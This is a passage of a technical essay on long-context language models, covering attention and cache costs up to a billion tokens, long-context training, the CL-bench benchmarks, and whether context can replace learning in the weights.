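The largest test of the idea so far is Moonshot's Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a window of a million tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention in most of its layers, whereas its predecessor used ordinary attention in all of them. Attention often puts much of its weight on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. The paper points out that researchers have measured how far a newer design reduces this, but only up to 128,000 tokens. It adds that Moonshot's report covers a million tokens but gives benchmark scores without such measurements, so the report can't show that the new mechanism produced the scores.

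### Positions and training on long texts

Even with unlimited memory, a model can't simply process longer texts than it was trained on, partly because of how it represents word order. Shuffling the earlier tokens and their keys leaves the sum in the attention formula unchanged, so most models add order through rotary position encoding. This method treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The match between a query and a key then depends on the distance between the two tokens. Some pairs rotate more slowly than others, and training on texts of 32,000 tokens never produces the angles that the slow pairs reach at 60,000.

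Engineers deal with this by slowing the rotation, so that long distances produce familiar angles, and then training the model further on long texts. The base sets the speed, and a higher base means slower rotation. Liang and colleagues raised the base from 500,000 to 2 million to extend Hunyuan-A13B's context window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Kimi K3 has no position encoding, so there is nothing to rescale. Its linear layers process tokens in sequence and let old contents fade, which presumably gives the model enough information about order.

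Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute for the same reason that reading them does, so developers usually leave it until late in training. DeepSeek-V4 started with sequences of 4,000 tokens and moved up to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million. V4.1-Flash could start at 64,000 because it used sparse attention from the beginning, and DeepSeek extended the length to a million after 34 trillion of its 45 trillion training tokens.

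Long-context training can keep improving a model beyond the tens of billions of tokens at which many academic experiments stop. Liang and colleagues trained Hunyuan-A13B on 200 billion tokens and tested it along the way with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one planted sentence in a long text. The score was close to perfect after 20 billion tokens, which suggested that training could stop, but the probability the model gave to the correct answer kept rising until about 150 billion. On a harder set of questions about long texts, the score rose from 68.7 to a peak of 79.4 at 100 billion.

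Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, looked for a formula that would predict such gains. They trained models in 109 configurations, with five sizes and various amounts of training on short and then long texts. Their measure, LongPPL, is the error in predicting words that depend on distant context. To find these words, they used a separate model and kept the ones it predicted well from the full text but much worse from the nearest 4,000 tokens. The results fit

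log(LongPPL) = A/N^α + B/S^β + G/L^γ + C

where N is the number of weights (leaving out the tables that encode the vocabulary), S the number of tokens in short-text training and L the number in long-text training. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Each kind of investment reduces its own term, with diminishing returns, and none can remove the others. When Qiao and colleagues fitted the formula to the smaller models, it predicted the results of the next size up with an average error below 2 per cent. It also held for a 1.2-billion-parameter model that they trained on about 100 billion long-text tokens, over eight times the largest amount used in the fit. That model was still improving at the end, and the gains carried over when they extended it to 128,000 tokens and fine-tuned it for search and tool use.

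The fitted C is negative, so with enough training the formula would predict an error below zero, which is impossible. The formula was also fitted only to small models and sequences of 32,000 tokens. It doesn't include window length as a variable, so it can't be used to estimate what training at a million tokens requires, let alone a billion.

### Windows in 2026

When Gemini 2.5 Pro was current, Epoch AI estimated that context lengths were growing about thirtyfold a year. At that rate, Gemini's million tokens would have become 30 million a year later. The leading open-weight models have not kept up this pace. DeepSeek-V4, V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3 are all limited to a million tokens, as is the Korean model Solar Open 2. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the previous version was limited to 128,000 tokens, and a hybrid architecture with linear attention made the longer window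 possible.

Serving costs have limited the length of a released context window at least once. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but decided against releasing it because it was too expensive to run. The 2026 designs use their efficiency gains mainly to make a million tokens cheap to serve. DeepSeek's reports describe agents that reread the same long history at every step of a job. The company keeps the long-range cache of V4.1-Flash on disk for at least 72 hours so that a returning agent doesn't have to process that history again.

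### From a million tokens to a billion

We can use the published figures to estimate each design's cache size at the context length Patel had in mind. The table includes only the long-range cache, and we assume that its size per token stays the same.

| Design | Cache per token | One million tokens | One billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 layers, ordinary attention | 328 KB | 328 GB | 328 TB |
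| The same, three quarters linear | 82 KB | 82 GB | 82 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.6 KB | 3.6 GB | 3.6 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.89 GB | 0.89 TB |

Patel's objection mostly no longer holds for memory, because a billion tokens in the V4.1-Flash format would take up less than a twentieth of the memory in one GB300 system.

The amount of computation is still a serious obstacle. Four indexers in V4.1-Flash scan the full context, and this work grows in proportion to the length. If a million tokens add a quarter to the computation for each generated token, a billion would multiply that computation by about 250. Reading the billion tokens would take on the order of as much computation as reading a hundred billion tokens in short contexts. For Hunyuan-A13B with full attention, it would be ten trillion. By this measure the newer design is perhaps a hundred times better, but the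 total still grows with the square of the length, as Patel said. These figures are extrapolations by a factor of a thousand, and nobody has shown that an indexer would still find the right entries among a billion tokens.

Training is also a problem. Few coherent texts are a billion tokens long, the length of ten thousand novels. V4.1-Flash updates its weights after every 100 million tokens of training data, so a single example of that length would contain as much data as ten updates use.

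Patel was therefore right about the attention that most models used in 2025. Whether DeepSeek's changes are the breakthrough he asked for depends partly on the definition, because the models are still transformers, the type of network he was talking about, but most of their attention has been rebuilt. A less extreme target may also be enough. Epoch AI guesses that about 40 million tokens could hold several months of work experience, provided that text and audio capture what matters. In the V4.1-Flash format, that many tokens would need a 36 GB cache and roughly eleven times as much arithmetic per generated token as a short context, which is demanding but within reach of present hardware.

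### The lower bound that lost its assumption

In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song gave a mathematical reason to doubt that a cleverer algorithm could compute ordinary attention without all those comparisons. Their theorem, as restated in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), is that for every q > 0 there are constants D, B and C such that no algorithm can compute attention in O(n^(2−q)) time with an error of at most n^(−C) on every input whose queries and keys have D log n numbers of size up to B√(log n). If the numbers are somewhat smaller, Alman and Song have an algorithm that takes little more than linear time. In September 2026 Haverbeck and colleagues strengthened the impossibility result. They proved that when the values are between 0 and 1, no O(n^(2−q)) algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than always answering one half, which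 is never wrong by more than one half.

Both proofs assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula. SETH holds that as the formula's clauses get longer, the time required approaches that of trying all 2^n assignments. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that is far faster for every fixed clause length, so SETH is false. As they stand, the two theorems about attention therefore no longer rule anything out.

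The bounds on attention still hold if we replace SETH with the weaker assumption that a problem called Orthogonal Vectors takes close to n² steps. This problem asks whether two lists of n binary vectors contain a pair, one from each list, with no 1 in the same position. If it is hard, then so is the more complex problem of finding a nearly closest pair between two sets of n binary vectors, and the proofs show that fast attention would give a fast way to find such a pair. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, confirms that the conjecture about Orthogonal Vectors is still open and that the new algorithms aren't known to break it. He also proves a version of it without any assumption, but only for circuits with a fixed number of layers, which are a much weaker kind of computation than an ordinary program.

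An open conjecture is less reassuring now than it was in the summer of 2026, though. Several of the field's central conjectures were disproved within weeks, and Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, disproved another with a proof he credits almost entirely to AI. The results that lost their basis include a lower bound for Orthogonal Vectors with somewhat longer vectors.

Refuting this conjecture too would not supply a fast algorithm for attention, because the proofs show only that fast attention would give fast solutions to the other problems, not the reverse. An algorithm can also refute a conjecture and still save almost no computation. The algorithm that refuted the conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, takes on the order of n^1.9992 steps instead of n². With the same exponent, attention over a billion tokens would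 need less than 2 per cent fewer steps, before counting any overhead.

The bounds also apply only to algorithms that must approximate ordinary attention on every possible input. An indexer only has to work on the texts people actually use, and linear attention computes a different function. DeepSeek and Moonshot had built both kinds of model before SETH was refuted.

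## How well do models use a long context?

A model can use more of its context window well on some tasks than on others, so one model can have several effective context lengths. A test that is too easy makes the model's context look more usable than it is.

### Why finding one sentence is a weak test

In Liang and colleagues' version of the needle-in-a-haystack test, the planted sentence says that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the question asks for the best thing to do in San Francisco. Because the question repeats nearly half of the planted sentence, the model can find it by matching words and then copy what follows, which requires little more than a text search. The usual pass-or-fail score also doesn't show whether the model was sure of its answer or barely got it right.

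Harder tests remove these shortcuts. Suppose an auditor gives a model a year of a firm's correspondence and asks who must be paid for the March delivery. If one letter names the supplier and a later one mentions that a competitor has bought that supplier, the model has to link the two facts. If the auditor asks which customers are in Germany, the only evidence may be a letter that mentions an office opposite Cologne Cathedral and shares no words with the question. To check whether the firm ever broke its own payment terms, the model has to compare all the letters with all the invoices, because no single passage contains the answer.

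RULER, a set of tests from 2024, was an early step in this direction. It plants several facts at once or makes the model follow a chain of variables through the text. It also made effective context measurable, as the greatest length at which a model still reaches a set pass mark. The results from that period are now out of date. The notes page *long context* cites a 2024 paper in which Llama 3 could use only half of its 128,000-token window, and a Chroma report in which 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as the input grew.

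Two harder tests give a rough idea of how well models used long contexts in 2026. MRCR hides several nearly identical requests in a long conversation, such as eight poems on one subject, and the model has to reproduce a particular one. Graphwalks fills the context with a list of links between the points of a network. In one version the model names every point that links directly to a given point, and in the other it follows links outwards for several steps. An April 2026 newsletter by Doroshenko lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 74.0 on MRCR with eight hidden items. On Graphwalks beyond 128,000 tokens, it lists the model at 58.5 on the direct-link version and 45.4 on the multi-step version.

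Models also have difficulty understanding a whole document. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tests them on complete online discussion threads. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0 when it answered straight away and 66.7 when it first reasoned step by step. Newer models don't always do better. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.7, while the older Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.4.

### What CL-bench tests

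Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test whether models can learn something new from supplied material and then apply it. Experts wrote 500 contexts, including the legal system of an invented country, a programming language with its own syntax, product manuals, and measurements of electrons moving through a magnetic field. Some contexts alter real facts, so a model that relies on what it learned in training will make mistakes. The inputs average 10,400 tokens and none exceeds 65,000, so all fit easily into a modern context window. Without the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9 per cent of the 1,000 tasks tested.

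The 1,899 tasks have an average of 16.6 pass-or-fail requirements each. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement. In one task, the context is the documentation of a drone delivery system. A user wants hazardous goods flown out urgently in gusting wind, and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use the command, but its safe alternative left out the mandatory airspace request, the drone's number and the destination. The answer met only two of the four requirements, so it got no credit.

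Dou and colleagues tested ten models, which solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. There is no human baseline, so we can't tell what a careful newcomer would score with the same material.

Most models solved roughly 25 to 35 per cent of the tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, but 5 to 10 per cent with contexts beyond 32,000 tokens. GPT-5.1 did best at the longer lengths, solving 16.2 per cent.

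The strict grading may exaggerate this decline. If a task has 17 requirements and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 93 per cent, it meets all 17 in 29 per cent of such tasks. At 87 per cent, it does so in 9 per cent. This calculation is only an illustration, because in practice a model's misses are concentrated in certain tasks. But a model that solves a third as many tasks may be getting only slightly more details wrong.

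More reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, helps mainly with long contexts. At up to 4,000 tokens, reasoning often made almost no difference, but the benefit grew with length. Over all lengths, GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent, and Kimi K2's rose by 5.7 points. GPT-5.2 gained little or nothing in several kinds of task, and with high reasoning effort it solved 18.1 per cent, fewer than GPT-5.1.

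### Newer models on everyday material

In April 2026, Tencent and Fudan University published a companion benchmark, *CL-bench Life*, which tests newer models on messier contexts such as group chats, private notes, bank statements and workout logs. It uses the same judge and all-or-nothing rule.

| | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 10,400 | 19,400 |
| Average of ten models | 17.2% | 13.8% |
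| Best model | GPT-5.1, 23.7% | GPT-5.4, 19.3% |
| Best model beyond 32,000 tokens | 16.2% | 23.1% |
| Its failed answers that ignore relevant context | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| Its failed answers that misread or misapply context | 61.5% | 79.7% |
| Its failed answers with format errors | 35.3% | 13.2% |

A failed answer can contain several kinds of error. The tasks in the two tests differ too much for the columns to show progress. In both tests, though, when the best model fails, it has usually used the context but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro read a Slack channel shared by three colleagues and mistook the woman who had created the channel and written its rules for the boss, and the woman who made the final decisions for her subordinate. Many failures are also partial. GPT-5.4 meets at least 60 per cent of the requirements in about 77 per cent of the tasks.

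*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 3.7 per cent on the original CL-bench, with GPT-5.4 also serving as the judge. The study attributes the low score mainly to format errors and says the judge's strictness may also contribute. The result shows that scores from studies with different judges can't be compared, and it isn't evidence that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-5.1.

### The rules that models overlook

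*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined why GPT-5.1 solved under 23 per cent of CL-bench tasks although it met 76 per cent of the individual requirements. In the paper's example, a user supplies a 40,000-token description of an event log and asks the model to record anomalies. One rule in the description requires the model to flag a skipped event number with one exact label. A model that notices the gap but describes it in its own words fails, even though it found the right content.

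By their count, at least 55 per cent of all requirements concern local rules of this kind, 23 per cent concern the content itself, and the rest were unclear. The user's question gives no hint of about three quarters of the rules, yet almost all of them can be traced to the context. As in the Cologne Cathedral problem, a search for passages that resemble the question will miss them. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods, most of which search or reorganise the context or have the model check its own work. None improved the score by more than one point.

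The paper's own method did better. The model first lists every rule it finds in the context, then writes an answer, checks it against the list and repairs any violations. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.1 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1 to 22.3 per cent. Writing the list without the later check gave 26.1 per cent. A list made for a different task lowered the score below its starting point, and general self-criticism with the same amount of computation didn't help, so the gain came from the rules themselves. The model could evidently understand the rules, but often didn't apply them unless told to look for them first.

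Zhong and colleagues call most of the failures near-misses, which is a little generous. Only 281 tasks, about a fifth of all failures, failed on a single requirement. Fixing all of them would raise the score to about 37 per cent.

### Four possible causes of the decline

Distractors are the most obvious possible cause of poor performance on long contexts. Attention weights add up to one, so every additional token takes some weight away from the others. Suppose the exponential of a relevant token's attention score is 10,000 times that of an ordinary token. The relevant token gets half of the attention among 10,000 ordinary tokens, but only about 1 per cent among a million. A model can restore that half by adding 4.6 to the relevant token's score. This doesn't help against a distractor that matches equally well, such as last year's version of the same contract.

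The needle test is easy, but it helps isolate the effect of length because the question stays the same while the surrounding text grows. Liang and colleagues varied the text from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens and moved the needle sentence to different positions. In texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model gave the right answer a noticeably lower probability when the sentence was between 30 and 80 per cent of the way through. Length and position therefore do some harm even when the question is no harder.

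The same experiment offers some evidence for a second possible cause, too little long text in training. As Hunyuan-A13B trained on more long text, its weakness in the middle of the context shrank, and more of its attention heads specialised in finding and copying the relevant passage. But Liang and colleagues didn't train a second copy on the same amount of short text, so part of the improvement may have come from extra training of any kind.

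If distractors are the main problem, removing them should help. *Shapley Context Pruning* tried this on CL-bench by cutting the parts of the context it rated least useful. GPT-5.4 went from 3.7 to 4.0 per cent, a difference that isn't statistically significant, and Gemini Pro fell from 6.6 to 4.6. But pruning can also delete the scattered rules that Zhong and colleagues found decisive, so these results are only weak evidence that distractors aren't the main problem.

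Longer contexts may also come with harder questions. In CL-bench, the tasks that require finding a law in raw data or simulating a system have the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens, and the ten models solved only 11.8 per cent of them. The tasks on specialist knowledge average 8,300 tokens, and the models solved about 18 per cent. Some of the decline with length therefore probably occurs because the kinds of task differ. That can hardly explain the whole decline, because most models scored below 11.8 per cent on contexts beyond 32,000 tokens, which presumably included easier kinds of task too.

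In CL-bench Life, the mix of tasks also obscures the effect of length, but there it may make long contexts look easier rather than harder. Without reasoning, several models did worse as contexts grew. With reasoning, that pattern was no longer consistent, and GPT-5.4 did best on the longest contexts. But almost every context beyond 32,000 tokens in that test is a record of activity, such as a game log or a fitness and health diary. GPT-5.4 solved 30 per cent of the game-log tasks and 10 per cent of the diary tasks, so it may have done well on the longest contexts only because many of them were game logs. Padding the same tasks to several lengths would isolate the effect of length in both tests.

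The fourth possible cause of poor performance in a long context is the model's own earlier mistakes. When an agent works for hours, its context fills up with its own output, and it may treat a wrong figure from the first hour as established. CL-bench provides little evidence about this, because its later tasks build on standard solutions to the earlier ones rather than the model's own. An experimenter could test it by giving two copies of a model equally long transcripts of the same job, one with correct earlier steps and one with errors, and comparing what they do next. If only the copy given the errors does badly, the errors are the cause, not the length.

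### How much of the shortfall is due to length

On CL-bench, most models failed 65 to 75 per cent of the tasks with up to 4,000 tokens, where length can hardly be a problem, and 90 to 95 per cent of those with more than 32,000. Roughly three quarters of the failures on the longest contexts would therefore be expected even if length made no difference. Length explains at most the remaining quarter, which also includes the effect of harder tasks. This estimate applies to tens of thousands of tokens, and length may well matter more at several hundred thousand.

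Liang and colleagues found that models' weakness in the middle of a text is shrinking, which suggests that training is reducing the part of the problem caused by length. The lower scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that progress in using what a model has read is less even. The newest models still seem to be improving at work with a lot of source material. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gives them multi-week projects with thousands of files. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher on these projects than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As in chess ratings, a lead of that size means winning about 63 per cent of the time. On another of the company's tests, which involves reasoning over professional documents, Astra met every criterion in 31 per cent of attempts, up from 27 per cent. Both tests also depend on planning and general reasoning,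 so the gains don't all come from better use of context.

Zhong and colleagues got their improvement without training the model, just by making it write down the rules first. Developers could presumably train models to do this unprompted, which would help on short contexts as much as on long ones.

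## Could a very long context replace learning in the weights?

A model that kept a record of all its past work in its context might never need to change its weights. It could look up what a client rejected in March as easily as what the client wrote this morning. Epoch AI has estimated how long such a record would be.

### How many tokens a year of work takes

The most complete record would be a video of the worker's screen. Epoch AI assumes 250 tokens per image and two images a second, or 500 tokens a second. At that rate, a million tokens would cover about half an hour, ten million nearly six hours, and ten billion about eight months of continuous recording. Ten billion tokens would cover three years of work at eight hours a day and 230 days a year.

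Text is far more compact. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute, which adds 60,000 tokens. It rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. A lower estimate of 40,000 tokens a day for reading and thinking comes to 44 million in three years.

| Record of work | Tokens per day | Tokens per year | One million tokens hold |
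|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, two images a second for eight hours | 14.4 million | 5 billion | half an hour |
| Screen, one image a minute for eight hours | 120,000 | 44 million | 8 days |
| Text, Epoch AI's estimate | 100,000 | 35 million | 10 days |
| Text, lower estimate | 40,000 | 15 million | 25 days |

The yearly figures count every day, including weekends. The two text estimates differ mainly in how much silent thought they include. With one hour of thinking a day instead of six, Epoch AI's method would also give 40,000 tokens. Recording video instead of text makes a much bigger difference, since a day of screen video takes 144 times as many tokens as Epoch AI's day of text. Most of that comes from the video's frame rate, and at one image a minute the difference nearly disappears.

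On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei when a model would match a video editor with six months' experience, and Amodei guessed one to three years. He said that a million tokens can be days of human learning, which fits the text estimates, and he called longer contexts an engineering problem. Six months of experience would come to between 7 and 18 million tokens of text, which the most memory-efficient designs of 2026 could already store in a small part of one server's memory.

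A long context is harder to rely on when many copies of a model work in parallel. If a thousand copies each work for a year, together they produce 35 billion tokens of experience, far more than any one copy could read. Training could in principle combine their lessons in one set of weights that all the copies use.

### How a fixed network can learn from its context

Suppose a prompt gives two examples of an unknown rule, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and asks for the answer to 4. An ordinary learning program might assume that y = wx, start with w = 0 and adjust w to reduce the squared error. One step of gradient descent then gives

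w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

where η is the step size. With η = 0.2, w is 0.2 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 3, and the program answers 12.

Linear attention, which some 2026 models use in most of their layers, can produce the same answer without computing w. If each xᵢ is a key, each ηyᵢ a value and the number 4 the query, the output Σᵢ (q·kᵢ)vᵢ is 4 × 1 × 0.6 + 4 × 2 × 1.2 = 12. The network's weights haven't changed, but it responds as if it had trained a small model on the examples. Later layers can carry out more steps of this training.

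In-context learning is less consistent in real language models. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, cite research in which it approximates gradient descent when that is the best strategy, and other findings that its behaviour changes with the size of the model and the variety of its training data. *Nested Learning* (2025) adds that researchers have mostly studied in-context learning in transformers trained to predict the next token, so little is known about it in general.

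Learning from context has two clear limits. A single pass through the network can perform only about one learning step per layer, so dozens in total, while training takes thousands or millions. The examples also have to fit in the context window. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) notes that one worked example of complex reasoning can exceed 10,000 tokens, so a million-token window holds fewer than a hundred examples of that length.

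### The same facts in context and in training

Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts under two conditions. In one, they put documents containing the facts into its context. In the other, they fine-tuned it on the same documents, usually for 200 to 1,000 steps, and then asked it questions without the documents in context.

One dataset about fictional celebrities tests whether a model told that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film can say who directed it. With all 3,600 training examples in context, Gemini answered such questions almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, it scored near zero, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four names offered. It always chose wrong names that had come at the end of sentences in training. Context also clearly outperformed fine-tuning in a test of 69 short syllogisms,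 with premises such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon."

A more realistic dataset has 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Context still did better than fine-tuning on this dataset, but by a smaller margin. The fine-tuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts in the articles led to the same answer. Context barely helped when the articles gave only one fact about a category.

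These results favour context, but not necessarily very long context. On the largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues gave the model only an eighth of the documents, partly because the articles were repetitive and partly because longer contexts caused interference. They also tested only one model, which is now old.

Fine-tuning improved a great deal when the training data also included conclusions that a model had drawn from the facts in context. It then often worked better than putting the facts in context. *New News* (2025) found the same pattern with invented news. Plain fine-tuning did worse than context at every model size, but in Qwen2.5-14B the gap closed when the model first wrote its own paraphrases and explanations to train on. Weights can evidently hold such facts in a usable form, but training on the bare text often doesn't put them there. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How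 to Retrieve It* (2026) shows that changing a model's internal state during fine-tuning changes how it can retrieve the fact later.

Fine-tuning does better than in-context learning when the task is to absorb a regular pattern from many examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tested 18 open models of up to 13 billion parameters on artificial languages, each with a grammar that generates strings of symbols. The models saw up to 1,024 correct strings with no instructions. They were then scored on whether they gave new correct strings a higher probability than strings with one error, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

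With 512 examples, every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning. Average scores for in-context learning ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 across model families, but that comparison stopped at 32 examples to fit the shortest context windows. When both methods had the same number of examples, fine-tuning still did better in most models, and its lead grew with more examples. In-context learning did worst when the language used tokens that rarely appeared in the models' training data. On related languages with altered rules, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original.

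A job needs both kinds of learning. A new employee has to know facts, such as that the Hamburg office closed in May, which a model can learn well from context. The employee also has to learn the house style from hundreds of edits, which is more like learning the artificial languages.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a theory of when each method must win. Let I(Q;D) be the information that the material D holds about the questions Q, and I(Q;D_w) the information in the part that fits in the window. C is the most that fine-tuning can store, and K is what a model can gain just by correcting its initial expectations. Then

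- context wins if its average gain exceeds min{I(Q;D), C} + K
- fine-tuning wins if its average gain exceeds I(Q;D_w) + K

If all the material fits in the window, fine-tuning can beat putting it in context only to the extent that the model fails to use what it has read. By this reasoning, the models in Ghosh and colleagues' test had the information they needed in context but didn't use it. A longer window helps when some of the material doesn't fit, but it doesn't fix that failure.

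### Whether a model can imitate a learner

Sceptics doubt that reading any amount of context can replace years of learning. They start from the idea that language models acquire most of their knowledge by imitating human writers.

The sceptics offer a thought experiment with the Atari game Breakout. A program starts with random weights and improves over a million rounds because its code keeps changing the weights in response to the score. A transformer learns to predict the program's moves from a record of these games, and an engineer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. It may well play as skilfully as the program did. But the program would keep improving over the next ten million moves, and the sceptics predict that the frozen transformer would not, even with all ten million moves in its context.

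An ideal imitator that could search every possible program would find the teacher's learning procedure and run it, but a transformer can only find the closest approximation its layers can compute. To keep up with the teacher, it would have to reproduce in its activations the effect of millions of updates to another network's weights. The sceptics think the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out, and a system that does so is training rather than imitating. For the same reason, they expect a model to be able to imitate someone who has studied category theory for a month, but not the years of learning that person would need to build a field missing from the training data.

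Defenders of long context answer that a model doesn't have to learn everything in one pass, because it can write down a conclusion and read it on the next. A model with 80 layers that writes a million tokens can go through 80 million layers in sequence, so it has plenty of steps. But little information gets from one pass to the next, because results from the upper layers can reach the lower layers only through the token the model writes. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so a million carry about two megabytes, while a single training step can adjust billions of numbers.

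Defenders of long context also compare the KV cache to updated weights. Once a model has written a good explanation of a new concept, the stored keys and values change how it processes everything that follows. Sceptics reply that on every pass the model reads its notes as if it had never studied them. This slightly overstates the problem, because each layer can use what the layers below it computed about the earlier text. But the lowest layers do start again from the tokens alone, and the model has to build any understanding on top of them within a fixed number of layers.

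Another reply is that companies no longer train models by imitation alone. Reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards a model for learning from its early attempts, so it might produce a general ability to learn in context. The sceptics doubt this too, but the Breakout example doesn't settle the question, because the transformer in that example never receives a reward itself.

The experiments so far are small. In one, a recurrent network learned to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and it kept learning correctly until round 100. The strategy only has to remember a count and an average for each machine, so the result only shows that imitation can pass on a very simple learning procedure. To test more complex procedures, an experimenter could end the training record before the teacher has finished improving and see whether the student outperforms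 everything in the record. A student that only reaches the teacher's level faster may have memorised a good strategy.

### A new branch of mathematics

Both sides use the same hard case, in which a language model is trained on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. The model then gets several linear algebra textbooks in its context. The question is whether it could solve difficult problems that the books don't cover, and extend the field.

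Sceptics say a very long context could not replace learning in the weights. The concepts of linear algebra depend on one another, so a sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't yet understand matrices. A student studies for months, after which the early chapters of the textbook seem obvious. A model with frozen weights would have to work out what eigenvectors are from the text every time it writes a token. Defenders of long context reply that the model could write many explanations, keep those that work best for it, and learn through reinforcement learning to look for a better one when it is confused. This might be slow, but people also took a long time to develop linear algebra.

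In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, Gemini could reason about "gruds" and "abmes", nonsense words it had never encountered. But these were only new names for dogs and mammals, and the model had already learned how categories and their properties work. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a long context could replace learning in the weights.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ran the nearest real experiment, described in *Introducing talkie*. They trained models on text from before 1931, the largest with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens, and tested whether the models could learn to program from a few Python functions in the context. Each model had a hundred attempts per problem. All the correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to an example. One prompt contained a function that encodes text by moving each letter five places forward in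 the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Results improved slowly but steadily with scale.

This supports the sceptics only weakly. A few sample functions provide much less material than a textbook, and these models are tiny by current standards. Models of the same design trained on the modern web did far better, but they had seen code in training. A fairer test would keep one subject out of a large model's training and then compare three copies. The first would have the textbook in context, the second would also have time to write its own explanations, and the third would train on the textbook and its own exercises. If the sceptics are right, the first two should fall behind the third as the problems require longer chains of new concepts.

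Even if context works in principle, the record of a new field would be too long for current open-weight models. They accept one million tokens, while one mathematician's work over ten years comes to 150 million by the lower estimate and 350 million by Epoch AI's. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the old ones better as a result. The essay considers this cumulative learning the weakest part of current models' continual learning. It adds that models may not need it for every kind of discovery, since they already seem to have produced new insights without it. Solving an open problem with existing concepts requires much less new understanding than building a field does.

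For the field itself, combining context with training looks more promising than context alone. The model could work in context until a concept is settled, write explanations and exercises about it, and then train on them, much as Lampinen and colleagues did with simple facts. But that is still learning in the weights, using training material the model produced in context.

### Knowledge that nobody writes down

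The budget of 35 million tokens a year assumes that words capture what matters in a job. Patel objects that they don't, and Epoch AI concedes that the objection has some truth. Its main reply is that a model with a very large context window could use idle hours to review the day's work, connect it with earlier cases and rewrite its own context, instead of just keeping a record of its experience. This practice is called sleep-time compute. Reinforcement learning could teach the model which rewritten contexts lead to better work. Images and sound can also be turned into tokens, and a trained KV cache could hold information that sentences can't express.

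*ReasonCACHE* showed that a prefix of trained vectors placed before the prompt can give a model reasoning skills while its weights stay fixed. The prefix is trained in advance and then frozen, so the model doesn't learn during use. But a system that kept training its prefix on new experience would run a real learning procedure, with updates that accumulate, and the sceptics' argument about imitation wouldn't apply to it. They consider the updating indispensable, but the updated numbers could in principle be stored in the context, if there is room for enough of them.

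Some of the missing knowledge is never recorded on a computer. Epoch AI notes that companies would need to digitise much more of their daily work, and a model can't learn from an unrecorded remark in the corridor, either in context or in its weights. A longer record can also hurt performance. On Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business, some go off course and lose large sums well before their context is full.

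Training a model to make good use of a year's experience would be slow, too. Ten thousand practice records of 35 million tokens each add up to 350 billion tokens, less than one per cent of what DeepSeek used to train V4.1-Flash, although attention makes each token in such a long record need more compute. The time required is a bigger problem. Epoch AI warns that when a single run lasts weeks or months, researchers must wait that long to learn whether a new method works.

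## How far can notes, retrieval and summaries go?

An agent is a language model running in a loop, in which software called the harness carries out the model's commands, such as opening a file or running a test, and adds the results to its context. When work spans months, current agents keep only the latest part in context, store the rest elsewhere and retrieve pieces when needed. Because the harness determines what the model receives at each step, the same model can recall earlier work well in one harness and poorly in another.

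### A coding task that outgrows the window

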